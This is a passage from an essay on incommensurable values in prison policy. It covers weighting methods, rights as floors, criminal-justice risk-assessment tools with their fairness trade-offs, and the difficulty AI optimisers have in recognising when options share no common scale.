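Hare's answer is to take the sugar, which here means choosing X. Both drafts offer an even chance of shorter sentences or better prisons, and X leaves the ministry $1m better off whichever it gets. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports this answer by arguing that we should compare gambles by *stochastic dominance* even when some outcomes can't be compared. Here that means matching the outcomes of X and Y by how likely they are, regardless of which reading of the law produces them. S+ is then paired with S and R+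 with R, and X is better in both pairs.

Others, including the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, argue that the official need not prefer X. If the court reads the law narrowly, X will give her S+ and Y will give her R, and she has no preference between those. If it reads the law broadly, X will give her R+ and Y will give her S, and again she has no preference. So she already knows that, whatever the court decides, she won't think X gave her the better result. It seems odd to require her to prefer X now.

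Hare may still be right, because X has the higher average score across the two readings at every value of ℓ the official finds reasonable. At ℓ = 0.2, Y is better by 228 points on the narrow reading, and X is better by 232 on the broad one. At ℓ = 0.5, X is better by 72 on the narrow reading, and Y by 68 on the broad one. X's advantage is always four points larger than Y's. The official has no preference in either column only because she can't settle on a value of ℓ, and she doesn't need one to see that X is better overall.

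This won't persuade someone who denies that the official's attitude is a set of complete rankings. Building on Hare's puzzle, *Hard Choices Made Harder* sets out several requirements that each seem plausible and proves that no theory of choice for ambivalent people can meet them all. A ministry that makes many such choices has an extra reason to side with Hare. Over a hundred choices, it would expect drafts like X to produce about the same mix of policies as drafts like Y, for $1m less each.

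### Ruling options out

None of these rules determines whether the official should choose S or R, and she also has to justify her choice to people who weigh liberty and safety differently. Public procedures can help, and the first step is to remove options that nobody should want.

Dominance is the least controversial test, but it removed none of our three policies. A ministry can go further by removing any option that is worse than another at every reasonable weighting, as K is worse than R. If parliament dropped its limit of one bill, the ministry could also remove S, because doing both R and S scores 210 points more than S alone, whatever the value of ℓ. The official would then only have to choose between R alone and both, which means deciding whether to shorten sentences in prisons that were already better. Doing both scores higher than R alone if ℓ is above 0.22, which covers most of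 her range.

People who disagree about much else can often agree on what to remove. Sen's example is slavery. Adam Smith would probably have given markets a larger place in a society without slaves than Mary Wollstonecraft would, but they didn't have to settle that to agree that slavery should end. Two officials who set ℓ at 0.2 and 0.5 can likewise agree to replace K with R today and argue about sentences later. The procedure depends on agreement about which weightings are reasonable, and someone who cares much more about public spending may not agree to replace K.

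Treating *rights as floors* is another way to remove options. A floor is a minimum that the state must secure for each person before it pursues any other goal. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of such entitlements, including bodily health and security against assault. If some options violate a fundamental entitlement and others don't, she sees an "extremely strong case" for removing those that do (quoted in Stein's *Nussbaum*, 2009).

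Suppose every prisoner is entitled to a working toilet and to see a doctor when ill, and present conditions fall short. K and S leave conditions as they are, which rules them both out. If R brings all 10,000 prisoners up to the standard, we can choose it without comparing liberty with safety.

Stein, a utilitarian, thinks the approach fails because some entitlements can never be fully met. A prisoner with a degenerative illness may never have good health, but another nurse could always help him a little. If people below the floor have absolute priority, the ministry must keep paying for nurses before it spends anything on people above the floor, however little good the last nurse does. Lowering the floor whenever the cost is too great for the benefit would avoid this, but Stein points out that it would bring back the utilitarian comparison of benefits.

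The problem is smaller if the floor covers only how the state itself treats people. The ministry can give every prisoner a toilet and then stop spending, but no amount of money will guarantee that nobody is assaulted.

Stein also complains that Nussbaum has no principle for conflicts below the floor. This matters for S and R because Nussbaum's entry for bodily integrity includes both moving freely from place to place and being secure against violent assault. The liberty that S restores and any assaults that R prevents fall under the same entitlement, and her list doesn't rank them. Giving everything below the floor priority over everything above it is also a comparison, of the kind Griffin called trumping. The floor replaces an exchange rate between values with a strict order of priority, so Stein thinks Nussbaum is wrong to present this priority as a denial of commensurability.

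### Where the weights come from

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* tries to rank the remaining options. The analyst scores each option on each criterion, gives every criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Health services have used such methods to divide their budgets. In *‘Real-world’ health care priority setting using explicit decision criteria*, Cromwell, Peacock and Mitton (2015) reviewed published examples and thought that explicit criteria can help people make funding decisions openly and systematically.

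In a common version, the best option on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores zero, and the others fall in between.

| Criterion | K | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Public money | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Serious offences | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Prison conditions | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These scores come from the original figures, but the weights have to come from people. An analyst might ask a panel to imagine a policy that scores zero on every criterion, and to say which one they would most like to raise to 100. That criterion gets a weight of 100, and the panel rates a rise from zero to 100 on each of the others against it.

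Suppose the panel ranks avoiding 500 serious offences first, with a weight of 100, and thinks that gaining 1,000 person-years of liberty matters 40% as much, for a weight of 40. It gives the $60m a weight of 24 and better conditions a weight of 10. R then scores 110, K 68 and S 64. If the panel thinks the liberty matters as much as the offences, S scores 124 and comes first. Each person-year is worth 0.2 offences under the first set of weights and 0.5 under the second, which are the values of ℓ that our two original evaluators held. The panel has therefore chosen a value for ℓ, even though nobody mentioned an exchange rate.

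Choosing equal weights still means taking sides. With 25 for each criterion, S and R tie at 50, but this makes the $60m worth as much as 500 offences, which prices an offence at $120,000. It also makes better conditions worth 500 offences, ten times what either evaluator thought.

They can also break a tie between two policies when someone adds a third that nobody would choose. Suppose the third policy has the same benefits as R but costs $200m, so R dominates it. The new policy now scores zero for public money, and R's score on that criterion rises from zero to 75. With the weights still equal, R's total rises to about 69 while S stays at 50. The analyst can prevent this by making the weight for money four times as large, because that criterion now covers a range of $240m instead of $60m. Panels are likely to miss this if they think the weight shows how much money matters in general.

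*‘Real-world’ priority setting for service improvement in English primary care* collects criticisms of such techniques, including that they turn a complex social process into a mechanical exercise and wrongly assume that nobody will game it. A panel member who wanted R, for instance, could propose the $200m policy. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, calls a compromise *principled* if people reach it by a rational method, such as a reasoned assignment of weights, and raises the more basic question of whether this is possible when the values are incommensurable. If reason doesn't favour 40 over 100 as the weight for liberty, then the panel's figure records its members' choice without justifying it.

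The analysis is still useful if the ministry treats the weight as an open question. S scores higher than R when liberty's weight is above 86. If the ministry publishes that figure, citizens can see how much weight they would have to give liberty to favour each policy.

### Deliberation and commitment

Some philosophers would leave the open question to citizens. A ministry might bring 100 people together over several weekends to hear from victims, prisoners and prison staff, and then vote. Eyal (2024), in *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, identifies two main arguments for doing this when values are incommensurable. The first is that deliberation produces a decision where reason alone doesn't determine one. The second is that it shows respect for the people the decision will hurt, which makes the policy more legitimate. Eyal thinks neither argument justifies democratic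 deliberation on health policy.

The argument from decisiveness is weak, because a minister or a coin toss could also settle the matter, and with three options majority voting might produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. The argument from respect seems stronger for prisons than Eyal's conclusion implies, because prisoners often can't vote and seldom get a hearing. But it depends on who takes part. If the 100 citizens chose R by 55 votes to 45 without hearing from any prisoner, those who stayed locked up longer would have little reason to feel respected.

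Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, gives public procedures a more limited role. The paper starts from two values, producing as much health as possible and helping those in greatest need. Curing ten people of cancer might gain 300 QALYs, while giving 11,000 people a device that slightly reduces their risk of short sight might gain 330. Maximising the total would mean choosing the devices, so the total can't be all that matters.

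Need and total health often conflict in ways that are harder to settle. Herlitz imagines one allocation that gains 30,000 QALYs and scores 0.5 for meeting serious needs, and another that gains 20,000 and scores 0.7. He uses the small improvement argument to conclude that neither is better and that they aren't equal. In his proposal, the substantive values first eliminate ineligible options. Society then chooses among the rest by its *collective commitments*, which are reasons it has created by deciding what kind of society it wants to be. This extends Chang's will-based reasons from individuals to the public. Because the substantive values apply first, no commitment can bring back an option they have eliminated.

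Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that incommensurability is a better basis than equal value for letting citizens choose between the remaining options, because it lets substantive criteria keep their force while leaving a real role for the decision process. If S and R were exactly equal, another $1m of savings in S would make S better and leave the citizens nothing to decide, whereas if they were incommensurable, the choice would stay open.

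For our ministry, the first step removes K. In the second, the ministry might appeal to a public commitment to imprison fewer people, which would favour S, or to a public commitment that nobody should leave prison more dangerous than they entered it, which would favour R. A new minister would have a better reason to respect a commitment made by the whole society than one made only by her predecessor.

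But Herlitz says that healthcare lacks such commitments today, and English sentencing law is not obviously better, since it lists its purposes without ranking them. To use his second step, a ministry would first have to get the public to make a commitment, and people who prefer S would push for a different one from people who prefer R.

Changing what the ministry reports would take less agreement. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that some of the costs and benefits in effectiveness analysis are probably incommensurable, and discusses replacing one-dimensional measures. The ministry could replace them with the separate accounts that Sunstein favoured, though someone would still have to choose between the options.

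### Is any option free of serious wrong?

All the procedures so far help to answer "what shall we do?", which Nussbaum (2000) calls the obvious question in *The Costs of Tragedy*. She thinks we should sometimes also ask the *tragic question* of whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but she argues that it can't help with the tragic one and often hides it by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

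Suppose the state owes prisoners sentences no longer than they deserve, as well as toilets and doctors, and that present sentences are too long. Under R, the state repairs the prisons but still holds people longer than they deserve. Under S, it corrects the sentences but leaves those still inside in conditions that no court ordered. Under K, it commits both wrongs. The ministry's cost-benefit totals for S and R don't show that the state would still be wronging thousands of people under either option.

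Asking the tragic question doesn't help the official choose between S and R. Nussbaum values it because it leads us to ask how society could be arranged so that people face such choices less often. In our example the answer is easy to see, because only parliament's limit of one bill prevents doing both, which would remove both wrongs. When England's prisons were nearly full, an official could have chosen the less harmful of early release and worse overcrowding. By asking the tragic question, she would also have asked why the country had lengthened sentences for two decades without providing enough prison places or probation staff.

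Nussbaum thinks that if we have set the entitlements sensibly, a conflict between them is a sign that society has gone wrong somewhere. Stein replies that because some entitlements are insatiable, such conflicts exist in every society, however well run. If every unmet need counted as a wrong, every prison policy would be tragic and a ministry would learn nothing by asking the question. It would learn more if the question covered only wrongs that the state itself commits and could have avoided. Some people will be robbed under any policy, but a prisoner has no working toilet because the state put him in that cell and didn't repair the toilet.

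## What do risk-prediction tools in criminal justice measure, and what do they leave out?

If the ministry chooses S, it still has to decide which prisoners to release early. Courts and prisons in many places use risk assessment tools to help make such decisions. These are questionnaires or statistical models that score how likely someone is to do a particular thing, such as commit another crime. *Precision justice* explains that the tools compare data about a person with the records of other people "like" him.

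A risk score is relevant only to the offences row of the ministry's table. It doesn't measure what a prisoner deserves or how much another year inside would harm him. But the people who build and use the tool still make value judgements at every stage, including some that look purely technical.

### From a record to a recommendation

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. The state needed beds for the people who would now stay longer, so it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In 2002, its courts adopted a risk-assessment tool meant to find the least risky quarter of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) documents the tool's design and effects.

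Its designers had to choose a *label*, the event that the tool predicts. They chose a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Measured recidivism depends on this choice. Among Virginia's nonviolent offenders, 12–16% had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, but 33–40% had a new felony charge. The label also counts a fraud and a murder as the same event, so a judge can't tell from a high score which of them to worry about.

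The designers then studied 1,500 past offenders to find *predictors*, the characteristics associated with reconviction. They gave points for age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier prison terms, among other things. Some of these are also reasons to punish a person more severely, but others, such as unemployment, clearly aren't. Being unemployed doesn't make a theft worse, but it could now help send the thief to prison. Virginia dropped the socioeconomic questions when it revised the tool in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration, sentence lengths, racial disparities or reoffending changed as a result.

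The *score* is the sum of the points. It is an ordinal scale in Stevens's terms, because it ranks defendants without giving anyone's probability of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool, but even under ideal conditions its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both tools could still sort many defendants by risk, though it is unclear how much the judges already knew about that risk.

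A *cut-off* turns the score into a recommendation. Virginia set its cut-off so that a quarter of defendants would fall below it, to match the legislature's goal. It did not weigh the harm an offence does against the value of a year of liberty, but every cut-off implies a view of how the two compare.

A *false positive* is someone the tool rates high-risk who doesn't reoffend, and a *false negative* is someone it rates low-risk who does. Suppose a false negative is *k* times as bad as a false positive. If a man has a probability *q* of reoffending, the expected harm is *qk* from releasing him and 1 − *q* from detaining him, so detaining him does less expected harm when *q* is above 1/(1 + *k*). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the court should detain anyone with a risk above 28%, while at 15 it should detain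 anyone above about 6%.

This calculation counts no loss when someone who would have reoffended is detained, but our two evaluators do, because they value everyone's liberty. Suppose that detaining a man for six months would prevent *q* serious offences on average. Leaving money aside, an evaluator should detain him only if *q* is more than half of ℓ. The cut-off is 0.1 for the evaluator with ℓ at 0.2, and 0.25 for the one with ℓ at 0.5, so they could accept the same scores from the same tool and still release different people.

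The judge makes the final decision. In Virginia, she gets a cover sheet with a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which an official ticks if the defendant scores below the cut-off. The score itself is on a later page, and she is free to ignore the recommendation. Fewer than half of the defendants whose box was ticked avoided the jail or prison term that the guidelines recommended.

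### A gain without an exchange rate

The best-known evidence for using such tools comes from bail, the criminal justice decision that prediction ought to be most likely to improve. According to *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017), the law gives bail judges a narrow, measurable aim, which is to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct to a minimum. Sentencing judges also have to balance aims that are hard to measure, such as retribution and mercy.

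Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City court cases from 2008 to 2013. The model combined many small decision trees and used only information that the judge had at the bail hearing. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome the model was trained to predict was a missed court date, which they call "crime" for short.

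The main difficulty was that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, treat those ten as jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how everyone in this comparison behaved, because the judges released them all.

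In a simulation for the whole city, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation released people whom judges had jailed, so it relied partly on estimates of how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and calculated that the courts could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

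Suppose our jurisdiction got the same percentages. Its judges now jail defendants before trial for a total of 1,000 person-years each year, and the defendants they release commit 400 serious offences.

| Policy | Person-years in jail | Serious offences |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 1,000 | 400 |
| Model, same jailing | 1,000 | 301 |
| Model, same crime | 581 | 400 |

On these two criteria, both ways of using the model dominate the judges' decisions, so an official can prefer either to present practice without knowing what liberty is worth. To choose between them, she needs ℓ to compare 419 person-years of liberty with 99 offences. The two options are equal when ℓ is about 0.24. The evaluator with ℓ at 0.2 would accept only 84 extra offences for that much liberty, so she would choose less crime. The evaluator with ℓ at 0.5 would accept 210, so she would choose less jailing. An official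 who finds every value from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable can still reject the judges' decisions, but she can't say which of the two options is better.

The gain is also only in the totals. Reaching 301 offences at the same level of jailing with the model means jailing some people whom the judges would have released, and those people are worse off. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the judges would have released them.

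Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may care about more than the variable the model predicts, such as violence in particular or racial inequity. They test the gain against both, and it holds up. But researchers can only test aims they can measure in the data. If a judge releases a risky defendant because he is the only person caring for his mother, the model will count the release as a mistake. Once we also measure the effects on families, the model's policy may no longer dominate the judge's.

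Some judicial decisions are nevertheless plain errors. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* (2024). In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated a much-discussed experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. But algorithms did better in three other datasets, especially when people weren't told immediately after each answer whether they were right. Judges work under even worse conditions, because a judge who jails a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

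### What judges did with young defendants

The New York result came from a simulation in which judges followed the model. Virginia's judges were free to disregard the tool, so Stevenson and Doleac could measure what happens when people use a tool alongside their own judgement.

Judges did use the scores. Defendants who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who weren't, before and after its adoption, they found no overall change in incarceration. People with low scores spent less time behind bars, while people with high scores spent more. This should have reduced crime, but they found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

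The more likely explanation is that the judges also had other aims, which showed most clearly in how they treated the young. The evidence was against the idea that prison made high-risk people worse, because incarceration reduced their reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

Youth often reduces a defendant's blame, but it raises his risk score because it is one of the strongest predictors of crime. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the tool had disadvantaged young defendants compared with older ones, and simulated how large that disadvantage would have been if judges had always followed its recommendations.

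| Change for the young, relative to older defendants | Judges' actual use | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

If two people with the same criminal record, aged 20 and 40, each steal a car, a judge who wants to prevent crime by locking up the riskier of the two should lock up the 20-year-old. If she wants to give each what he deserves, the younger man's age may instead be a reason to treat him more leniently. Better data could make the prediction more accurate, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

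A designer could subtract points for youth to account for lower blame, but the total would then no longer measure risk. The designer would also have to set an exchange rate between desert and safety by deciding how much extra crime a given reduction in blame is worth. The judges' decisions don't reveal this rate, just as the ministry's choices didn't reveal ℓ.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". The caution is sensible, because judges who spare young defendants might underestimate how often young people reoffend. But the law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so the pattern is less likely to be a mistake. If the judges meant to spare the young, earlier research that counted such decisions as prediction errors overestimated how much a tool could improve on judges. That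 includes the New York study, if bail judges are similarly reluctant to jail teenagers.

Discretion also helped people without a good claim to leniency. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. Across the state, the study found no evidence of a change in racial disparities, although it couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants.

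*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment with fictional cases. Some judges read only a description of a defendant, while others also saw an estimate of his risk. With the estimate, the chance that a judge would imprison an affluent defendant fell from 59.5% to 44.4%. For a relatively poor defendant, it rose from 45.8% to 61.2%. The figures may not carry over to real courts, but they show that people can interpret the same kind of information differently depending on whom it describes.

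A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. Virginia had a separate tool for sex offenders, which could raise the upper end of a recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. It was meant to allow longer sentences, but sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. Judges may face public anger when someone they release attacks another person, whereas hardly anyone notices when someone stays in prison unnecessarily. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover, since a judge could share the blame if a release went badly.

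Albright (2024) found stronger evidence for this in bail decisions. Judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, so she could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50%. If this is because recommendations protect judges' reputations, part of a tool's effect comes from changing who takes the blame, and even a tool that predicted badly could have that effect.

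### The same score in two groups

People also disagree about whether risk tools are fair between groups. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both cannot also have the same error rates for both.

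Four quantities are involved, and each can be measured separately for every group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

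The tool correctly rates *p*(1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating, it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two gives the share of the whole group who are false positives. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both group A and group B, but 50% of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B do.

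| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or about 17% |

A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. But among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. If the rating adds a year to a sentence, those in group A will serve about 12 weeks more on average.

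Adjusting the tool to equalise the false positive rates makes another measure unequal. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 371 of the group's 500 reoffenders. The false negative rate would then be 74% in group A and 40% in group B. We could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 40% without changing either false negative rate, but a high-risk rating would then mean a 60% chance of reoffending in group A and only 39% in group B.

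Chouldechova defines *predictive parity* as equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, and *error rate balance* as equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that identifies at least some reoffenders can't have both. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so COMPAS would have unequal error rates at any cut-off that gave it predictive parity.

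This is a conflict between requirements, like the one Arrow found for methods of voting, and it would arise even if everyone had an exact exchange rate between liberty and safety. Anyone who thinks one requirement matters more can still rank the possible tools. But the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either requirement, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

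### Which kind of fairness?

Northpointe's side has a good argument for putting reliability first. In our example, people rated high-risk have a 60% chance of reoffending whichever group they belong to, and the tool treats them alike. The false positive rate is higher in group A because more of its members have that level of risk. If the ministry raised the cut-off for group A alone, it would release people from that group while detaining equally risky people from the other. A judge also has to act on a rating before anyone knows who will reoffend, so she needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

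The argument depends on how accurately the records measure reoffending. If half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only 60% of those in group B, the records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the table. If every reoffender in group B is equally likely to be caught, the 180 recorded reoffenders among its 300 high-risk people imply 300 actual ones. A high-risk rating would then mean a 60% chance of reoffending in group A and certainty in group B, but the records would show 60% for both groups, so nobody could detect the difference from the records alone.

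Supporters of error rate balance care more about who is harmed by mistakes. A man who would never have reoffended isn't helped by the statistical reliability of his rating, and it seems unfair that people like him should be more likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in one neighbourhood than in another. But balancing error rates requires either different cut-offs for different groups or a less accurate tool, and a less accurate tool means more victims, more prisoners or both. Many of those extra victims may live in the same neighbourhood as the people the change was meant to help.

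The American scholar Ben Green thinks the debate is too narrow because it covers only the score. He would also ask why the base rates differ and why a high score should lead to jail. If it led to help with housing and work instead, the 200 false positives in group A would lose little and might benefit. The equation would still hold, but its consequences would be much less serious. Chouldechova likewise limits her analysis of harm to cases where a high score leads to a heavier penalty, and notes that the American federal courts designed one of their tools to guide efforts to reduce risk.

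Green's reply doesn't remove the hard cases. A court that must decide now what to do with a violent defendant can't wait for his neighbourhood to change, and offering him help may not protect his former partner right away. Moving money from jails to services is also a choice about safety, liberty and cost, much like the choice between S and R. But it widens the options, as Rittel and Webber would have wanted, and a ministry comparing only two versions of a score would never consider it.

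Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who both worked on the New York study, are more hopeful about the tools. They argue that algorithms in criminal justice fail because of poor design, not because of anything inherent in algorithms. That is plausible for a badly chosen label or a carelessly placed cut-off, which designers can correct. But better design can't remove the conflict between predictive parity and error rate balance while base rates differ between groups and prediction remains imperfect.

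### Present uses and rules

In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 US states that used risk tools in sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, which the First Step Act of 2018 required. It estimates the chance that a prisoner will be arrested or return to federal custody within three years of release, and it has a separate scale for violent offences. Officials use the result to class prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

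The risk class matters because it affects who can benefit from the Act's reward for rehabilitation. Eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes, but normally only those classed as minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison early. Two men could finish the same course, and one would go home sooner because he is older or has fewer past convictions.

Prisons also use predictions to manage people inside. Michigan, which has about 32,000 prisoners, planned to start testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Under the current system, a prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and which courses he can take. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state expects the new system, which it developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz, to predict violence about 30% more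 accurately, but the state's announcement didn't explain how it reached that figure.

The 30% is hard to interpret without an explanation. If the present method identifies 40 of every 100 prisoners who later become violent, the new one might identify 52, or 70, or the same 40 with fewer false alarms. In either of the first two cases, prisoners wrongly moved to a higher level would lose access to training, and the figure doesn't show how many that would be. The label is also ambiguous. A closely supervised man has few chances to hit anyone, so his clean record could mean that he isn't dangerous or that the supervision is working.

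In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) set out hopes that AI would reduce court backlogs, increase prison capacity, improve rehabilitation and help victims. According to Wired-Gov's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025), the plan runs for three years and includes the principle that AI should support human judgement rather than replace it. The ministry's press release, *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, describes a violence predictor that uses factors such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violent incidents. Officers would use it to assess threats on a wing, and to step in or move prisoners before violence starts. Age could therefore count against a young prisoner here too, and an officer rather than a judge would decide whether to make allowances for it.

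Much of what the government has introduced since then is administrative. The UK government's *Prisons and probation* progress page lists new software to stop prisons releasing people by mistake and a national launch of digital probation services in April 2026, including an AI transcription tool called Justice Transcribe. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reported that the National Audit Office found transcription was speeding up probation decisions in the early-release scheme. A transcription tool doesn't rank people or apply a cut-off. It can save an officer time whatever she thinks about releasing a prisoner early, though an error in a transcript could mislead her.

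The government intends to explore using AI to identify children who may need early help to keep them out of crime, and it set up an expert panel on the subject in June 2026. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* gives official figures showing that 33% of children who have been in care receive a caution before they turn 18, compared with 4% of those who haven't. Suppose a tool predicted cautions with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups. By Chouldechova's equation, it would wrongly flag about 20% of the children from care who would never get a caution, and under 2% of the others. Flagging a child may be a good use of money if it brings the family extra support, but if it brings extra police attention, it could produce some of the cautions the tool predicted.

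Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Other tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending are lawful but "high-risk". Under the Act, these authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties. Developers and users of high-risk tools will have duties concerning data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

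A tool like Virginia's would probably fall into the high-risk class, since it scores people whom a court has already convicted and relies heavily on their records. A model that flagged a child as a future offender because of his family and schooling would be much closer to being banned. Britain is no longer bound by EU law, so its own government and Parliament will have to decide which tools to ban.

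## What does an AI optimiser do when the options share no scale?

Risk tools predict one kind of event, and a person then decides what to do about it. A ministry could delegate more by asking a program to choose between S and R. The program would probably be an *optimiser*: its designers give it options and one or more objectives, and it finds the option that best meets them. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built this way can't tell when two options are incommensurable.

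### Two ways to optimise

Engineers often handle several objectives by *scalarisation*, which turns them into one number, usually a weighted sum. The ministry's cost-benefit analysis was a scalarisation. It priced a year of liberty at $50,000 and better conditions at $2,000 a prisoner, so S came to $90m − 300*p* and R to 200*p*, where *p* is the price of a serious offence. If a programmer sets *p* at $150,000, the program picks S by $15m. At $200,000 it picks R by $10m, and at exactly $180,000 the two tie at $36m. The tie means that the program rates the policies as equally good, because it would pick S+, the version of S that saves another $1m, over R. The program will not report at any price that neither policy is better and that they aren't equal.

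Planning software in self-driving cars works the same way. According to Wang, it scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then picks the one with the best score. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how a car should distribute risk.

*Pareto optimisation* needs no weights, because it only discards dominated options and keeps the rest. Wang's example is a simulation of American liver transplants by Bertsimas and colleagues, who compared hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers across a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but makes the organs' journeys longer and riskier. The researchers showed which rules did worse than others on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

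In our example, the method keeps K, S and R. It would also keep a policy that matched S on liberty and conditions and saved $1m more, even if that policy led to 3,000 more offences than K. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which a Pareto test can't settle either.

Pareto optimisation can't show that two options are equally good. Suppose policy E is like S, except that it gains 800 person-years instead of 1,000 and saves $50m instead of $40m. At $50,000 per person-year, the 200 missing years are worth exactly the extra $10m, so S and E are equally good for anyone who accepts that price. Pareto optimisation keeps both, just as it keeps both S and R, and its output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

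Its users don't expect it to make the final choice, as Wang acknowledges, but that choice is the difficult part. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, note that choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes is itself the question of fairness. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that a system has to act, so it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Spizzirri thinks that an arbitrary pick gives up any claim to follow human values. That claim is too strong, because Sen's rule of maximisation permits either S or R. The rule allows an official to discard K and then toss a coin, so a program that does the same also complies with it.

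### The identification problem

People can usually tell whether they prefer one option, find the options equally good, or are torn between them. Wang calls an AI agent's inability to distinguish these cases the *identification problem*.

*Policy entropy*, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability across possible actions, doesn't solve this problem. An agent that gives S and R a 50% chance each has higher entropy than one that gives them 10% and 90%. But the even split could arise because the agent has poor information about reoffending or because S and R have the same score, and the entropy would be the same in both cases.

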